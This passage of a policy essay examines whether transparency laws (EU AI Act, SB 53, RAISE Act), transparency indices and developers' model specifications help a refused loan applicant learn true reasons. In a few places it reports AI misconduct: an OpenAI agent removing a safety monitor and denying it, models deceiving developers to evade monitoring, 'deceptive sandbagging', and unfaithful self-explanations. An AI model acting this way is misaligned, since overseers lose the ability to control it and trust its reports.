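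In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model actually was.

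The models in these two experiments are now out of date, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. This doesn't necessarily make their explanations safer to rely on, since people who rarely see errors may stop checking for them.

### The applicant as a reader

The participants in all these experiments had to decide whether to accept advice on a question whose answer they often didn't know. A refused loan applicant, however, may know facts that show the decision is wrong. If the bank's letter cites debts of 40,000 euros and she owes 4,000, she will see the mistake at once. A loan officer who compares the letter with her file will not, because the file contains the same wrong figure. The explanation could therefore help her get the loan even if it doesn't help the officer.

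None of the experiments tested whether explanations help applicants reverse wrong refusals. A suitable experiment would give some refused applicants the true reasons, some a plausible but false account, and some no reasons, then count how many wrong refusals each group reversed. The results with language models suggest that a long, fluent letter may persuade people to accept a refusal they should have contested. Vredenburgh's advisers could reduce that risk, since someone who reads a hundred such letters is more likely to notice an error they all share.

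If the purpose is to help the applicant succeed next time, accurate reasons may still not be enough, as with the family that met the asset limit and was refused again. If the purpose is respect, experiments on decision accuracy cannot show that explanations have failed, because the bank would owe her its reasons even if they improved nobody's decisions. Those reasons would have to be the real ones, because inventing a reason is disrespectful.

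The experiments cast the most doubt on a bank's practice of relying on loan officers to catch a model's errors by reading its explanations. Such a bank should occasionally slip a wrong recommendation with a convincing explanation into the officers' work and count how many catch it before any letter goes out.

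## What transparency means in current rules for language models

Most laws written with language models in mind require transparency rather than explanations. Companies can comply by disclosing that AI is in use, documenting a model or publishing their safety plans. The main examples are two articles of the EU's AI Act and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most capable ("frontier") models.

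| Rule | Start | What companies disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | That a chatbot is AI, or that content is artificial | The people who encounter it, and software that reads hidden marks |
| AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 | How a developer built a general-purpose model and what the model can do | Authorities and business customers, with a summary of the training data for everyone |
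| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | How a developer manages catastrophic risks, and any serious incidents | The public (plans) and the state (incidents) |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same | The public and the state |

None of these rules gives the loan applicant a right to the reasons for her refusal. She still depends on the GDPR, American credit law or Article 86 of the AI Act for that. The newer rules could help her indirectly, though, by requiring companies to tell her that a machine was involved or to give the bank and the authorities what they need to investigate.

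### Notices and labels

Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot about her application. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the company that developed the chatbot to design it so that people are clearly informed, no later than the first exchange, that they are dealing with AI. The company can omit the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person.

Developers also have to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises businesses to check that their chatbot responses and marketing copy are marked. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and newer ones had to comply immediately. If a model writes the applicant's refusal letter, the text should carry a mark, but she won't see it on a printed page.

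Visible labels are required in fewer cases. Companies must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists a further duty to tell people when they are being analysed by a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data. None of these duties covers a private letter to one customer, so Article 50 lets the bank send her one written entirely by a model without telling her.

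A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* warns that national authorities may interpret the article differently. Companies that sign the code of practice the European Commission finalised in June 2026 can use it to show that they mark and label content properly.

The applicant can easily understand a notice that she is talking to an AI, and the bank's records can show whether it is true. But she can't use it to contest a refusal. At most, it might prompt her to ask whether the decision was automated, which the GDPR already requires the bank to disclose. The company responsible for a missing notice also doesn't have to answer for the refusal.

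### Documentation of general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Its developer will never see most of those products, let alone the applicant's file. Article 53 therefore requires information about the model as a whole. The developer has to:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request
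- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The first two duties mostly don't apply to free and open-source models, unless the Act classifies them as posing a systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 provides a form for the documentation. For each item, the form shows whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Developers who sign the code also promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could still check what a developer had claimed about a model it no longer sells.

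The Act requires developers to tell the authorities what the model is designed to optimise for and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters", which are the model's internal numbers. For a scorecard with twelve parameters, this would explain almost completely how the lender decides, because each parameter is the number of points for one fact about the borrower. A language model has billions of parameters, so its developer can at best describe what large parts of the network do.

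A bank that builds its own credit software on a rented model receives a shorter list. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's rules on acceptable use, the format and maximum length of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. If the developer states in the documentation that it didn't intend the model to make credit decisions, the bank has a good reason not to use it for them. But the list doesn't include how the model treats postcodes in loan applications, which the developer may never have tested, so the bank would have to test that itself.

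Engineers and officials can understand such documents. Officials can also check them, because the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models in August 2026, so the developer is accountable for what it writes about the model. The applicant gets only the public summary of the training data. She might learn from it that the model was trained on large parts of the web, which gives her nothing to contest.

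### Safety frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of their risk assessment.

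A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with the help of a model. The definition would not cover a lender that used a language model to unfairly refuse loans to 100,000 people.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The reports are confidential, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category doesn't cover false accounts that a model gives to other people, such as in a refusal letter.

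New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, but the Act doesn't require the office to examine how banks use the models.

These laws are strongest on accountability. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why. Regulators and journalists can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. The loan applicant can too, but a safety framework is unlikely to include promises about her loan.

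### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has measured how much companies disclose since 2023. It gives them up to 100 points, one for each item they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how customers use their models.

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covered ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score rose by 21 points to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, which covers 13 companies (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The decline is partly due to changes in the index, which added new items and rated some companies, including xAI, for the first time.

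IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that those two share no information about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. It concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole has little incentive either way.

Companies that sell only to other businesses disclose much more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four such companies about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may demand more before they buy. If so, a bank has some power, since it can refuse to rent a model whose developer won't document it.

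The researchers scored the companies before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could enforce Article 53. The next edition should give the first indication of whether legal duties lead companies to disclose more than concern for their reputation does. Even a perfect score would mean only that a company had published a lot about its model, not that people refused by the model get true reasons.

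### Developers' own rules on honesty

The laws on general-purpose models hardly touch what a model writes when someone asks it for reasons. The developers' own rules do.

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as truthfulness about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. That summary does not mention the model's reasons for its actions. An honest account of an action could include them, but a refusal letter can truthfully state the decision and how certain the model was without giving reasons.

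*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section that is more relevant. It requires the model to actively support human oversight and correction, make its actions legible, and flag evidence that it is misaligned or that oversight has failed. This would help a bank supervise the model, but the bank would not have to tell the applicant anything it learned.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) commits the company to transparency about the "important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", mainly through the Spec itself. Mowshowitz found this group of principles unchanged a year later. These are OpenAI's reasons for its rules, such as why a model should decline certain requests, and a reader can't learn from them why a model gave a particular answer. The commitment covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, though OpenAI encourages companies that build on its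 models to follow it.

The 2025 version also explains why OpenAI shows at most a summary of the chain of thought. The raw text may contain material that the model isn't allowed to put in an answer, and competitors could learn from it.

Anthropic demands more on this point in a similar document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The reasoning that Claude writes before an answer may explore different ideas, but it should lead into the final response and reflect the real reasoning behind Claude's behaviour. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, applied to the chain of thought. One reason the constitution gives for such strict honesty is that, as AI systems grow more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them, "both about themselves and about the world" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical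 Framework*).

Claude may, however, decline all or part of a task without explaining why, as long as it makes clear that it isn't helping fully. A passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* calls the alternative "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving worse help while implying that it is the best available. In the loan example, these rules would allow a refusal without reasons but not one with false reasons. They rightly treat false reasons as the worse failure, though the Court of Justice would not accept either kind of refusal.

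Microsoft published its own draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027. Microsoft is still asking for feedback on it, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Being able to control a model is different from being able to explain it. A bank could stop a model halfway through the applicant's file without learning why it was about to refuse her, although stopping it would give the bank time to find out.

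All of these documents describe how models should behave, and actual models fall short. OpenAI measured compliance with its whole Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the Spec. A week before releasing that version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

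The applicant can understand these rules because they are written in ordinary prose. But at best they accurately describe what the developer intended, and neither she nor the bank can tell from them whether the model behaved as intended in her case. If it didn't, the rules give her no procedure for complaining and no right to a correction, and the developer mainly risks damage to its reputation.

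### Two ways to read the change

On one reading, the duty has moved from explaining decisions to disclosing facts about products. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, justifies the new rules by noting that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so people may struggle to tell whether they were treated unfairly. Yet the duties that now clearly apply to language models consist of labels and documents. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it kept the August start date for Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. It postponed Article 13, which is supposed to make high-risk systems, such as banks' credit models, interpretable to the organisations using them, and which will now apply more than a year after Article 50.

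The broad meaning of "transparency" makes this shift easy to miss. The OECD's principle covers notice, documentation and reasons under one heading, so a government that requires only the first two can still claim to implement it. A bank could comply with Article 50, rent a model documented under Article 53 from a developer with an excellent safety framework, and still send an applicant a letter giving her credit history as the reason for a refusal when the cause was her postcode.

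"Moved" may be the wrong word, though, because none of the new rules repealed the old ones. The GDPR and American credit law apply to a loan refusal whether it comes from a language model or a scorecard, and SB 53 was never meant to cover loans. On this view, legislators added duties for new dangers and left the duty to explain a decision with whoever makes it.

The other reading goes further and holds that explicability requires the new duties when one model has many uses. The developer can't explain a refusal it never saw, and the bank can't explain it well without knowing how the developer built the model and where it tends to fail. Explicability has always included accountability as well as intelligibility, and accountability for a widely used model has to start with its developer. OpenAI makes a similar case in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says that more capable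 and more widely used systems need "a clear public framework for how they should behave".

Some earlier arguments support this. Edwards and Veale preferred duties that apply whether or not anyone complains, and Vredenburgh thinks that knowing an institution's general rules often helps people more than an account of one decision. Suppose a developer published a rule that its models must ignore names when assessing people. A consumer group could submit hundreds of loan files that were identical except for the name and compare the decisions. If the decisions differed, the group would have evidence of a broken promise without any applicant needing an individual explanation.

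But this works only if the documents contain promises about what matters to applicants, and most of the law's requirements concern training data, computing power and catastrophes. The honesty rules are also limited because they forbid deliberate deception, and an explanation can be false without being deliberately deceptive. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it gave an explanation learned from its training text. A model trained to be perfectly honest could likewise explain a loan decision by citing the reasons lenders usually give, because it has no better access to its own. Only a duty to check the explanation against the model's behaviour or internal activity would catch such errors.

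The second reading is therefore right about what developers need to contribute, but the current documents don't yet include it. Article 25 of the AI Act could close some of the gap. It will require a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A bank that builds credit-scoring software on a rented language model would be that provider. Since it will have to make the system's output interpretable, it could argue that it needs the model's full chain of thought for each credit refusal, or access to the model's activations. Article 25 has been postponed to December 2027, but a bank can ask for the same terms in its next contract. If the developer refuses, the bank can run an open-weight model instead.
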